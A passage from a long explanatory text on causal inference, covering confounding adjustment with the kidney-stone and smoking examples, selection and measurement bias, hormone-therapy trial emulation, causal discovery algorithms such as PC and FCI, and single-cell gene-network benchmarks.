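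| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on small stones and better on large ones, yet worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors preferred to keep open surgery for the difficult cases. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. Stone size therefore influenced both the treatment and the result:

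treatment ← stone size → success, and treatment → success

The joint distribution for this graph is P(size) × P(treatment | size) × P(success | treatment, size). Intervening on the treatment deletes the middle factor, which leaves

P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size)

where the sum runs over the two sizes. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so the adjusted success rates are

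- open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.83
- keyhole surgery: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.78

The unadjusted success rates weight the two stone sizes by each treatment's own mix of patients, while the adjusted rates use the same mix for both treatments. Adjustment raises the rate for open surgery from 78% to 83% and lowers the rate for the other treatment from 83% to 78%. Because two of the four groups defined by treatment and stone size have only 80 and 87 patients, the standard error of the adjusted difference is about 3 percentage points, so the advantage of open surgery could still be due to chance.

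### The back-door criterion

Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing what to adjust for. A back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X, such as the path from treatment through stone size to success. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if

- no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of X, and
- Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

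If so, the adjustment formula gives the effect of X on Y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Adjusting for a side effect of X that has nothing to do with Y is harmless, for example, although the first condition forbids it. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) credits Ilya Shpitser with a later criterion that closes this gap.

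The adjusted figures for kidney stones show causal effects only if adjusting for stone size blocks every back-door path. Bottou suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon may leave one open, because it could have affected both the choice of operation and its outcome. The date of treatment may also be a confounder. The records run from 1972 to 1985 and keyhole surgery was new, so its patients were probably treated later and may have benefited from better care in general.

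We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether to adjust. Suppose that the first two rows of the table described patients without and with a complication after the operation, instead of patients with small and large stones. The treatment would then cause the complication, and 75% of open operations would lead to one. Adjusting would hide that harm, and the unadjusted rates would be the right ones to compare if nothing else influenced both the treatment and the result. The arithmetic would be the same, but we would choose the other operation. We know to adjust for stone size because stones have their size before anyone treats them. Researchers therefore need some causal knowledge before they can use adjustment to gain more.

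### Adjusting for the wrong variable

It is tempting to adjust for everything on record. Epidemiologists traditionally counted a variable as a confounder if it was associated with the treatment, was associated with the outcome among people with the same treatment, and did not lie on a causal path from one to the other. Hernán and Robins's textbook shows how this can go wrong, using exercise, cervical cancer and a test for the lesions that precede the cancer:

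exercise ← health-consciousness → test ← lesion → cancer

This example uses invented numbers. Of 2,000 women, half are health-conscious and exercise, and the other half are not health-conscious and don't exercise. In each half, one woman in ten has a lesion. Every lesion becomes a cancer, and neither exercise nor the test changes this. A woman has an 80% chance of taking the test if she is health-conscious or has a lesion, which may give her symptoms, and a 20% chance otherwise. The table gives the number of cancers in each group.

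| | Took the test | Did not | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| No exercise | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 740 (3%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The last column correctly shows no effect of exercise. Yet the test meets all three traditional conditions, and an analyst who adjusts for it will calculate a risk of 10% with exercise and 18% without. The test is a collider on the only back-door path, so the path was blocked until the analyst adjusted for the test. Tested women who aren't health-conscious quite likely have symptoms, so among tested women, not exercising is a sign of a lesion.

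Sometimes adjusting for a variable removes one bias but introduces another. If taking the test also prompted women to exercise, lesions would influence both exercise and cancer, and the analyst would have to adjust for the test to block that path. This adjustment would again open the path through health-consciousness, which the analyst would also need to measure and adjust for.

### Selection bias

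A study that recruited only women who had taken the test would run into the same problem without anybody adjusting for anything. This is selection bias, an association that appears because the variables under study, or their effects, influenced which cases entered the data. Berkson's paradox is named after Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, who described it in 1946 for hospital records, where two unrelated diseases can be associated because each of them brings people to hospital:

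first disease → admission ← second disease

Selection bias can affect randomised experiments too. In another version of the textbook's street experiment, the investigator decides at random when to look up, and afterwards asks each pedestrian for permission to use the data. Suppose half of the pedestrians are shy, shy people look up 20% of the time and others 60%, and the investigator's behaviour has no effect on either rate. Shy people who feel tricked by her looking up refuse permission, and everyone else agrees.

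investigator looks up → permission ← shyness → pedestrian looks up

When she looked up, only the bolder pedestrians remain in the data, and 60% of them looked up. When she did not, both kinds remain, and 40% looked up. Her looking up therefore appears to raise the rate by half. The coin toss randomized her behavior properly, but the selection happened afterward. If she had recorded who was shy, she could have compared the bolder pedestrians alone and found that 60% of them looked up whether or not she did.

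### Measurement error

The graphs so far assume that the records are accurate. To represent measurement error, we need separate variables for the truth and for what somebody wrote down:

stone size → recorded size ← error

Adjusting for recorded size only partly blocks the back-door path from treatment to success, because the path runs through actual size. If clerks had recorded the wrong size for one patient in five, at random, the adjusted success rates would have been about 80% for open surgery and 81% for keyhole surgery. An analyst who adjusted for recorded size could then recommend keyhole surgery even though open surgery is the better operation.

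Random errors in measuring the suspected cause tend to make its effect look smaller. Suppose that a habit raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 30%, half of the population has the habit, and the records are wrong about whether one person in five has it. The recorded risks are then 14% and 26%, because each group contains people who belong in the other.

Errors that depend on the outcome are worse, since they can create an effect where there is none. Patients with lung cancer may think harder about how much they used to smoke than healthy people do, which adds an arrow from the disease to the record:

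smoking → recorded smoking ← lung cancer

This arrow would make smoking look harmful even if it were not. Researchers can guard against this by asking people about their habits before any of them falls ill, as in the large studies of smoking from the 1950s onwards.

### Smoking and the hidden gene

Those studies could not rule out a hidden common cause. It is always true that an unmeasured variable might confound an observational study, and Hernán and Robins's textbook points out that a critic who says only this has added nothing to what everyone knew. Fisher, the statistician who did most to establish randomised experiments, made a more useful objection. In the 1950s he proposed that a person's genetic constitution might influence both the inclination to smoke and the tendency to develop lung cancer:

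smoking ← gene → lung cancer

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by calculating how strong such a cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by k. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry it and p₀ the share of non-smokers. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

R = (1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

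R can never exceed p₁/p₀, however large k is. It also can't exceed k, because the numerator is at most k and the denominator is at least 1. So if smokers have nine times the risk, a gene that fully explains the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and must raise the risk at least ninefold.

The observed association was about that large. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the 1964 US Surgeon General's report combined seven studies that had followed people over time, and found that smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 54% of smokers would have to carry it for the gene alone to explain that ratio. If the gene multiplied the risk by 50, 74% of smokers would have to carry it. If it multiplied the risk by only 20, it could not explain the ratio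 even if every smoker carried it.

Some later versions of the condition are much weaker. *The impossible confounder*, which applies it to studies of COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the two ratios multiply to at least R. Under that version, a gene that was 3.3 times as common among smokers and raised the risk 3.3-fold could explain an R of about 10.9 (3.3 × 3.3). But by Cornfield's reasoning such a gene could explain an R of at most 3.3, and the formula above lowers that limit to about 1.9.

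Cornfield's calculation shows that Fisher's explanation needed a gene with an enormous effect that nobody had noticed, which was not apparent while the appeal to confounding stayed vague. It does not prove that no such gene exists. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives more of the credit for settling the dispute to trends over time. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, after smoking spread, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Some other new exposure could have caused the rise, but a gene alone could not. In 1996, long after the argument was over, a study of identical twins in which only one twin smoked found more lung cancer among the smokers.

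### Getting round a hidden cause

Researchers can sometimes calculate an effect despite a confounder they have not measured. Pearl's front-door method, which he published in 1995, uses a variable that lies between cause and effect. His standard example supposes that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs:

smoking → tar → cancer, and smoking ← gene → cancer

The method works only if every causal path from smoking to cancer passes through tar, no back-door path from smoking to tar is open, and smoking blocks every back-door path from tar to cancer. The following invented figures, chosen to favor Fisher's view, give the risk of cancer when half of the population smokes.

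| | Share with tar | Risk with tar | Risk without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Smokers have a risk of 14.4% and non-smokers 2.3%, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. The front-door calculation has three steps:

1. Find the effect of smoking on tar. Nothing confounds it, so setting people to smoke would give 80% of them tar, and setting them not to smoke would give 10% of them tar.
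2. Find the effect of tar on cancer. The gene confounds this through smoking, so adjust for smoking. The risk is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10% with tar, and 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7% without it.
3. Combine the two. If everyone smoked, the risk would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 7% = 9.4%. If nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 7% = 7.3%.

Smoking therefore adds 2.1 points, and the gene accounts for the other 10. As a formula,

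P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

where m is the state of the middle variable and x′ runs over all values of X. I made up the table from a model in which 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a gene that adds 20 points to the risk, while tar adds 3. The calculation recovers the true effect, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points, without using any information about the gene.

Real cases that meet the front-door conditions are hard to find. Smoke might damage the lungs in ways other than by leaving tar, and the gene might affect how well the lungs clear tar. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* relaxes the conditions under which the formula holds, but researchers still have to justify the causal graph.

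An instrumental variable comes before the cause instead of after it. It must influence X, must affect Y only through X, and must share no causes with Y. These are the conditions for an intervention in Woodward's sense, except that the instrument need not override X's other causes. A coin toss that decides who gets advice to stop smoking is a good candidate. Mary Sexton and Richard Hebel ran a trial of this kind with 935 pregnant smokers and reported it in 1984:

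advice → quitting → birth weight, and quitting ← hidden causes → birth weight

Comparing the babies of women who quit with those of women who did not would be unsafe, because the two groups may also differ in diet or income. But the coin made the two randomised groups alike in such things, apart from chance. About 43% of the women who received the advice quit, compared with 20% of the others, and their babies were on average 92 grams heavier. If the advice affected birth weight only by making an extra 23% of women quit, then

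0.23 × (effect of quitting) = 92 grams

and quitting adds 400 grams. This is probably too high, because some women smoked less without stopping altogether, and the calculation attributes the benefit to those who quit. Effects also vary between women. If the advice led nobody to go on smoking who would otherwise have stopped, the estimate is an average for the women whom the advice persuaded, and it need not apply to the rest. Dividing by a small number also magnifies mistakes. If the advice had changed the behaviour of only 2% of women, 5 grams of extra weight from better diet would have added 250 grams to the estimate.

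Another approach measures the confounding using an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. Suppose people who take aspirin have blood pressure 4 points higher than people who do not, but the difference was 6 points before anyone took it. If the hidden causes raise blood pressure equally before and after, aspirin lowered blood pressure by 2 points among those who took it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It too rests on an assumption that researchers cannot fully check from the data, namely that the confounding stayed the same.

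### Hormones and heart disease

The best-known conflict between observational and experimental evidence concerns hormone therapy after the menopause. By the 1990s it was among the most widely prescribed treatments in the United States, partly because many doctors believed it protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies and found a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease among women taking oestrogen with progestin. The Nurses' Health Study, one of the most influential of those studies, had followed about 120,000 American nurses by questionnaire since 1976.

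The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined treatment in a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The investigators stopped it early, in 2002, after an average of about five years. The rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher in the hormone group than in the placebo group (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%).

Many people concluded that confounding had biased the observational studies. Women who took hormones tended to be richer, better educated and more careful of their health, all of which protect the heart. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also made a different comparison from the trial. The nurses' study compared women who were currently taking hormones with women who never had. Many current users had started years before, so the comparison largely left out what happens soon after starting.

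A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 women in every 1,000 are prone to heart attacks and have a 10% chance of one each year, and that hormones raise this to 40% in the first year only. In that year there are 40 heart attacks among 1,000 users and 10 among 1,000 non-users. If a study then enrols the women who have not had one, it will expect 6 heart attacks the next year among the 960 remaining users and 9 among the 990 non-users. The hormones appear to reduce the risk by 31%, although their only effect was to cause heart attacks. No shared cause is involved. The study has selected women by an effect of the treatment:

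hormones → no early heart attack ← proneness → later heart attack

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' records as though they came from a series of trials. At the start of each trial, they compared eligible women who were just starting hormones with eligible women who were not. They kept each woman in her original group whatever she did later, as the analysts of the randomised trial had done. The table gives the ratio of the rates of coronary heart disease in the two groups, where 1 means no difference.

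| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 | 0.92–2.20 |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |
| Started within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 | 0.61–1.14 |
| Started later | 1.12 | 0.84–1.48 |

The large protective effect disappeared, and the estimate for the first two years pointed towards harm. Hernán and colleagues concluded that the remaining disagreement with the trial could be largely due to differences in how long the women were followed and how long after menopause they started hormone therapy. Most women in the trial started long after menopause, when many would already have had some arterial disease.

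The old and new results both came from the same nurses, so confounding cannot fully explain the original gap. But all four intervals include 1, and Hernán's group knew the trial's result before they began, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. The importance of timing is also uncertain. The difference between early and late starters could be due to chance in this analysis (P = 0.08), though it was clearer when the group corrected for women who later stopped or started hormones (P = 0.01).

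Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, recommend that researchers describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, and then imitate it as closely as the records allow. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* applies this method to Swedish national registers. Women who started the usual oral treatments had between 0.93 and 1.13 times the rate of cardiovascular disease of women who did not, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Women who started tibolone, a synthetic hormone, had 1.52 times the rate.

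## What can be learned without experiments

Researchers must already know part of the causal graph to adjust for stone size or to emulate a trial from nurses' records. Causal discovery aims to find the graph itself, and its most ambitious form uses only observational data. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991 and developed it further in their book with Scheines.

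### The assumptions

The PC algorithm relies on three main assumptions:

- The causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of everything that it does not affect.
- Faithfulness: the only independences in the data are those that the causal graph implies by d-separation.
- Causal sufficiency: no two of the measured variables share a cause that nobody measured.

Given the Markov condition and sufficiency, if two variables are dependent, then one causes the other or they share a measured cause (provided there is no selection bias). Faithfulness lets us infer from an independence that an arrow is absent, which is riskier. In an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, pill use and thrombosis would be independent,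 and anyone who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the pill has no effect on thrombosis.

### The PC algorithm step by step

Four of the variables in the harbour example form this graph:

pressure → storm → closure ← strike

Suppose an investigator has a very long daily log of all four but no idea what causes what. The PC algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Link every pair of variables, without arrowheads. This gives six links.
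2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent. Strikes do not depend on the weather, so the links from strike to pressure and from strike to storm go.
3. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent given one of their neighbours, then given two of them, and so on. Pressure and closure are independent given storm, so the link between them goes, which leaves pressure — storm — closure — strike.
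4. Find the colliders. Storm and strike have no link to each other, but both have a link to closure. If closure were the middle of a chain or a fork, storm and strike would be dependent until we conditioned on closure. They are independent without it, so both arrows must point into closure. Pressure and closure became independent only given storm, so storm is not a collider.
5. Orient any remaining link that would create a new collider or a loop if it pointed the other way. There are none here.

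The result is

pressure — storm → closure ← strike

The algorithm has correctly recovered two arrows from a log with no experiments and no information about the order of events. It cannot determine the direction of the link between pressure and storm, because storm is not a collider whichever way that link points.

Step 5 matters if the log also records late deliveries, which closures cause. Late deliveries and storms are independent given closure, so closure is not a collider between them. Since an arrow already points from storms to closure, the link between closure and late deliveries must point to late deliveries.

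A Markov equivalence class is the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so independence tests can't tell them apart. The harbour's class contains two graphs, one for each direction of the undirected link. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. If every variable is linked to every other, there are no independences to find, and the class for ten variables contains 3,628,800 graphs, one for each possible causal order. Most classes are much smaller. Steven Gillispie and Michael Perlman counted them for graphs of up to ten variables and found an average of fewer than four graphs per class.

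The algorithm would fail if the log also included the barometer's needle, because a needle that copies the pressure exactly violates faithfulness. Storms are independent of either the pressure or the needle given the other, so the algorithm would delete both links and leave storms unconnected to the pressure.

### Allowing for hidden causes

Causal sufficiency is rarely plausible outside a simulation. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines therefore developed a second algorithm, FCI (for "fast causal inference"), that does not assume it. FCI starts with similar tests but marks each end of a link that could be either an arrowhead or a tail. In the harbour example with four variables, it establishes only that closures do not cause storms or strikes. Storms might cause closures, but a hidden cause of both would produce the same independences.

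Including late deliveries in the data lets FCI conclude more. If a hidden variable caused both closures and late deliveries, closure would be a collider, and conditioning on it would make storms and late deliveries dependent. They are independent given closure, so FCI can conclude that closures cause late deliveries and that no hidden variable confounds the two.

FCI can also detect a hidden cause. Suppose two harbours tend to close on the same days, and each has its own strikes. If closures in the north caused closures in the south, northern strikes would predict southern closures. If neither harbour's strikes predict closures at the other, something not recorded in the log must be closing both, perhaps fog. Glymour thinks this kind of inference refuted Hempel.

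### What the shape of the noise adds

A dataset contains more information than its conditional independences. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM, a method that assumes linear equations, non-normal noise, no loops and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, the observational distribution determines the whole graph.

For example, let X be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N, where N is another coin flip of the same kind. Subtracting X from Y leaves N, which is independent of X. In the reverse model, Y causes X. The best straight line is then X = ½Y, but the remainder, X − ½Y, depends on Y. It is always 0 when Y is −2 or 2, and either −1 or 1 when Y is 0. No linear model with independent noise has Y causing X, so X must be the cause. If X and N had normal distributions, the remainder would be independent of the supposed cause in both directions, and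 the two models would be indistinguishable.

Patrik Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear relationships in 2009. They assumed that Y = f(X) + N, with the noise N independent of X, and showed that a model of this form usually cannot fit in both directions. Joris Mooij and colleagues later tested such methods on 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, such as altitude and temperature. The additive-noise method chose the right direction for 63% of the pairs, give or take 10 points, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

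### The causal hierarchy theorem

All these methods add assumptions to the data, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, observational data almost never determine the answers to all interventional questions, and interventional data almost never determine the answers to all counterfactual ones. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, because for any model one can construct another that gives the same observations but different results under some intervention, for example by replacing the arrows with a single hidden cause of everything. The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the observational distribution, so collecting more observational data would not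 help.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models of a treatment. In one of them, independent coin flips decide who gets treated and who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. The other has four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Treated? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

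In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. But treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second, because in the second model the patients whom the treatment would cure are exactly those who never get it.

Despite the theorem, observational data can help answer causal questions, and even in this example they narrow the answer. A quarter of all patients are treated and recover, and another quarter are treated and do not, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated must lie between 25% and 75%. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not rule out inferring causal effects from data and a partly known graph, as in the adjustment for stone size, or discovering parts of a graph under faithfulness.

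Assuming faithfulness would rule out the second model, in which the treatment affects recovery although the two are statistically independent. A researcher who made this assumption would conclude that the treatment does nothing, which would be wrong if doctors overlooked the patients who could benefit. More observational data could not reveal the mistake. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a related hierarchy theorem and concludes that assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions cannot be verified statistically, even in principle.

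### Objections to causal discovery

In a 1999 article, *Are There Algorithms That Discover Causal Structure?*, the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that the algorithms infer causes from data only by assuming conditions that nobody had shown to hold in real applications, and that the algorithms' supposed successes did not hold up when examined. They also pointed out that the mathematical guarantees require exact knowledge of which variables are independent, but researchers have only samples.

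Defenders reply that every causal conclusion from observational data needs assumptions, and that conventional methods often make stronger ones. An economist who regresses wages on schooling typically assumes that schooling affects wages rather than the reverse, and that nothing confounds the relationship, whereas FCI assumes neither. This is a fair reply to anyone who trusts the regression, but answering the complaint about the lack of real successes would require a comparison with experiments.

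James Robins and Larry Wasserman made a more precise objection, also in 1999. If a treatment and a later outcome turn out to be independent, faithfulness implies that the treatment has no effect and that nothing confounds the two. The rival explanation is that the treatment has an effect, but confounding nearly cancels it. Which explanation is more probable depends on how common researchers thought confounding was before they saw the data.

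A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the data place the correlation within 0.02 of zero. If there is no effect and no confounding, this will happen about 95% of the time. If there is confounding, assume the correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it lands in this range 2% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds will then be 98% sure that there is no effect and no confounding. But an epidemiologist who thinks that only one such relationship in a thousand is free of confounding will be less than 5% sure. A sample large enough to place the correlation within 0.002 of zero would raise this to only about 32%.

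Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson defended the opposite conclusion in the same volume. Neither side's starting odds seem right for every field. An epidemiologist has good reason to expect confounding because diet, income and education affect so many aspects of health, while an engineer studying a machine may have a nearly complete list of its parts and so less reason to expect it.

Near-cancellation is a problem even for people who accept faithfulness. For any particular faithful model, the probability that such methods make a mistake shrinks to zero as the sample grows. But in 2003 Robins and Wasserman, working with their former opponents Scheines and Spirtes, proved that when hidden common causes are possible, there are faithful models at every sample size in which the effects cancel so nearly that the method will probably give a wrong answer. Researchers therefore cannot calculate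 a valid margin of error in advance.

Such models are not rare. Suppose X affects Y directly with strength c and also through a third variable with strength a × b, where a, b and c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Exact cancellation has probability zero, but the total effect is within 0.1 of zero about 10% of the time. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 800 cases, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 80,000. With ten variables, a thorough search might test 11,520 correlations, one for each pair and each set of other variables to condition on. In a densely connected graph, none of these can be close to zero if the search is to be reliable. Caroline Uhler and colleagues (2013) used geometry to show that the share of models with at least one near-violation is surprisingly large and grows quickly with the number of variables.

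One remedy is to draw fewer conclusions. In 2006, Joseph Ramsey, Jiji Zhang and Spirtes proposed a conservative version of the PC algorithm. It checks each possible collider in several ways and leaves it unmarked if the checks disagree. It draws fewer arrows overall, including fewer wrong ones.

### Early tests on cells and yeast

Biology offers the best tests of these methods, because biologists can disturb thousands of genes and compare the results with an algorithm's predictions. In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues measured 11 signalling molecules in each of 5,400 human immune cells. The cells were studied in nine conditions, most of which involved a chemical that activates or blocks a particular molecule. Their algorithm drew 17 causal arrows between the molecules, of which 15 were well established and the other two had some support in the literature. It missed three known arrows. The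 algorithm predicted that the protein Erk influences the protein Akt, and when Sachs's group tested this by reducing the amount of Erk, Akt became less active.

This result is impressive, but it depended on interventions as well as observation. When the group used only cells without the targeted chemicals, they found just ten links and could not determine the direction of any of them. The published literature is also an imperfect standard for checking the links. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* reports that the causal connections between signalling proteins change with the biological context, so a causal link described in textbooks may be absent from the cells being studied.

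Marloes Maathuis and colleagues ran a purer test in 2010. They used measurements of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 ordinary cultures to try to predict what would happen in 234 mutants, each lacking one gene. Their method, IDA, first uses the PC algorithm to find an equivalence class. It then calculates the effect of one variable on another in every graph in the class, adjusting for the first variable's direct causes, and takes the smallest effect as a safe estimate. In the harbour example, a storm raises the probability of closure from 10% to 100% in both graphs, so IDA would report an effect of 90 points. Low pressure raises it from 19% to 82% in one graph and not at all in the other, so IDA would report zero.

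IDA's top-ranked effects included many more of the truly large ones than those picked by random guessing or by two standard regression methods. Observational data can therefore help biologists decide which genes to delete first. But the test covered only the top of a list of more than a million possible effects, and a method can do well there while getting most of the causal graph wrong.

Nicolai Meinshausen and colleagues (2016) used a larger yeast dataset, with about 160 ordinary cultures and 1,479 that each lacked one gene. They tested invariant causal prediction, which looks for sets of variables whose relationship to Y stays the same in every environment, whatever experimenters have done to variables other than Y. The full set of direct causes should pass this test, because the equation for Y is autonomous. The method reports only variables that belong to every passing set, and reports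 none when the data don't settle the question. In a related analysis of the same data, the method's inventors obtained eight confident predictions out of about nine million possible pairs, and six of the eight matched strong effects in held-back experiments.

### CausalBench

A larger test became possible when biologists learned to combine CRISPR, which can reduce the activity of a chosen gene, with measurements of thousands of genes in single cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two such datasets of about 163,000 cells each. For one, experimenters reduced the activity of 622 genes, one at a time, in a human leukaemia cell line. For the other, they did the same with 383 genes in retinal cells. Each dataset also contained about 11,000 undisturbed cells.

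Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues judged the predictions on cells they had held back. Their first measure is the average strength of the predicted links, meaning how far suppressing the first gene shifts the distribution of the second gene's activity. Their second is the false omission rate, which is how often suppressing one gene changed another when the predicted graph had no path from the first to the second.

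Interventional data made almost no difference at first, although in theory they should shrink the equivalence class and improve the predictions. The clearest comparison is between GES, which searches for the graph that best fits observational data, and GIES, the version that also uses interventions. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) gives these results for the leukaemia cells. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for agreement with databases of known interactions.

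| Method | Uses interventions? | Average strength | False omission rate | Agreement with databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | no | 0.154 | 18.4% | 0.022 |
| GES | no | 0.160 | 18.5% | 0.013 |
| GIES | yes | 0.155 | 18.2% | 0.023 |
| GRNBoost | no | 0.132 | 12.2% | 0.175 |
| SparseRC | yes | 0.355 | 17.3% | 0.046 |
| Mean Difference (top 5,000) | yes | 0.442 | 13.4% | 0.168 |

GIES did no better than GES. Methods that found almost no links at all had a false omission rate of 18.5%, so the methods in the first three rows learned very little. GRNBoost, which ranks genes by how well they predict one another and uses no causal theory, missed far fewer effects. More experiments did not help much either. The average strength for another method, DCDI-G, rose only from 0.177 to 0.183 when it received data on all the suppressed genes instead of a quarter of them.

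The last two methods in the table came from a 2023 public contest that rewarded better use of the interventions. Mean Difference is a very simple method that compares the average activity of each gene with and without the suppression of another gene, then lists the pairs with the largest differences. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes it and its close rivals as a new state of the art.

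This overstates how much the contest showed about causal discovery. Mean Difference uses one set of cells to estimate almost the same quantity that the first measure calculates from another set, so it was almost certain to score well. If gene A affects B and B affects C, Mean Difference will also list A as a cause of C. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones, and that the leading methods do not extend well to genes that nobody has suppressed. SparseRC, which learns a causal graph under explicit assumptions, ranked higher when only a quarter of the interventions were available.

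The early results were poor partly because cells violate the assumptions. Genes regulate one another in loops, and experimenters do not measure every relevant cause. Several algorithms were also too slow to handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on smaller groups, which turned genes in other groups into hidden common causes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods try to separate direct from indirect effects without giving up scale. If A raises B by 0.5 units per unit and B raises C by 0.6, then A raises C by 0.3 in total, although there is no arrow between them. In a linear model, if the matrix D holds the direct effects, the total effects are

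I + D + D² + … = (I − D)⁻¹

Experimenters can measure the total effects by suppressing each gene in turn, then invert the matrix of these effects to recover the direct ones. Because noise makes plain inversion unreliable, *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of regression that favours networks with few arrows. It applies this method to 788 genes in leukaemia cells, more than most earlier algorithms could handle.

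The most informative new test is *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026). They ran five methods on simulated cells, where they knew the true graph, then ran those five and a sixth on real melanoma cells. With ten simulated genes and clean measurements, the causal methods did very well. The best two scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct arrows, compared with 0.80 for Mean Difference and 0.53 for an updated GRNBoost. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best.

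On the melanoma data, the methods produced mostly different graphs. Sprengel and Velten measured the overlap between two graphs as the number of arrows they share, divided by the number that appear in either. For 40 well-measured genes, the largest overlap was 28%, between two variants of the same algorithm. For all 221 genes, no two graphs overlapped by more than 4.8%. At most one of these graphs can be right, and probably none is. The simulations suggest that the theory is sound, and that most of the trouble comes from noise, the number of genes and assumptions that don't hold in cells.

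Some researchers hope to replace missing experiments with predicted ones. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a neural network that predicts how cells would respond to interventions nobody has performed. Adding these predictions to real data reduced the false omission rate of the best CausalBench methods. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang tested four other models of this kind and found that they exaggerate the effects of interventions and make the inferred causal networks worse. The two findings may be compatible, because exaggerated effects would lead an algorithm to draw more arrows, and so to miss fewer real effects but add false ones.

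Programs do better on artificial datasets with familiar variables. In *Searching for What Matters*, they see only observational data, and the evaluator checks each hypothesis by intervening on the hidden model. The datasets include decoys that correlate with real causes but have no effect of their own. On a score that combines correct proposals with mechanisms found, the language-model agent reached 0.49 and its strongest competitor 0.35. But another language model had proposed the candidate mechanisms, using named variables from subjects such as finance and health, so an agent may have been able to guess some of the causal structure from the names. Using such background knowledge is legitimate, but it would help little with a gene that nobody has studied.

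## How to choose the next experiment

To learn how an unstudied gene interacts with others, a biologist has to disturb some genes and watch the rest, and every experiment takes time and money. Suppose the activities of three genes, X, Y and Z, are all correlated, but X and Z become independent given Y. If the biologist assumes faithfulness and no hidden causes, three causal graphs remain. They form a Markov equivalence class, so more observational data won't distinguish them. Experiments can, but how well depends on which gene the biologist sets.

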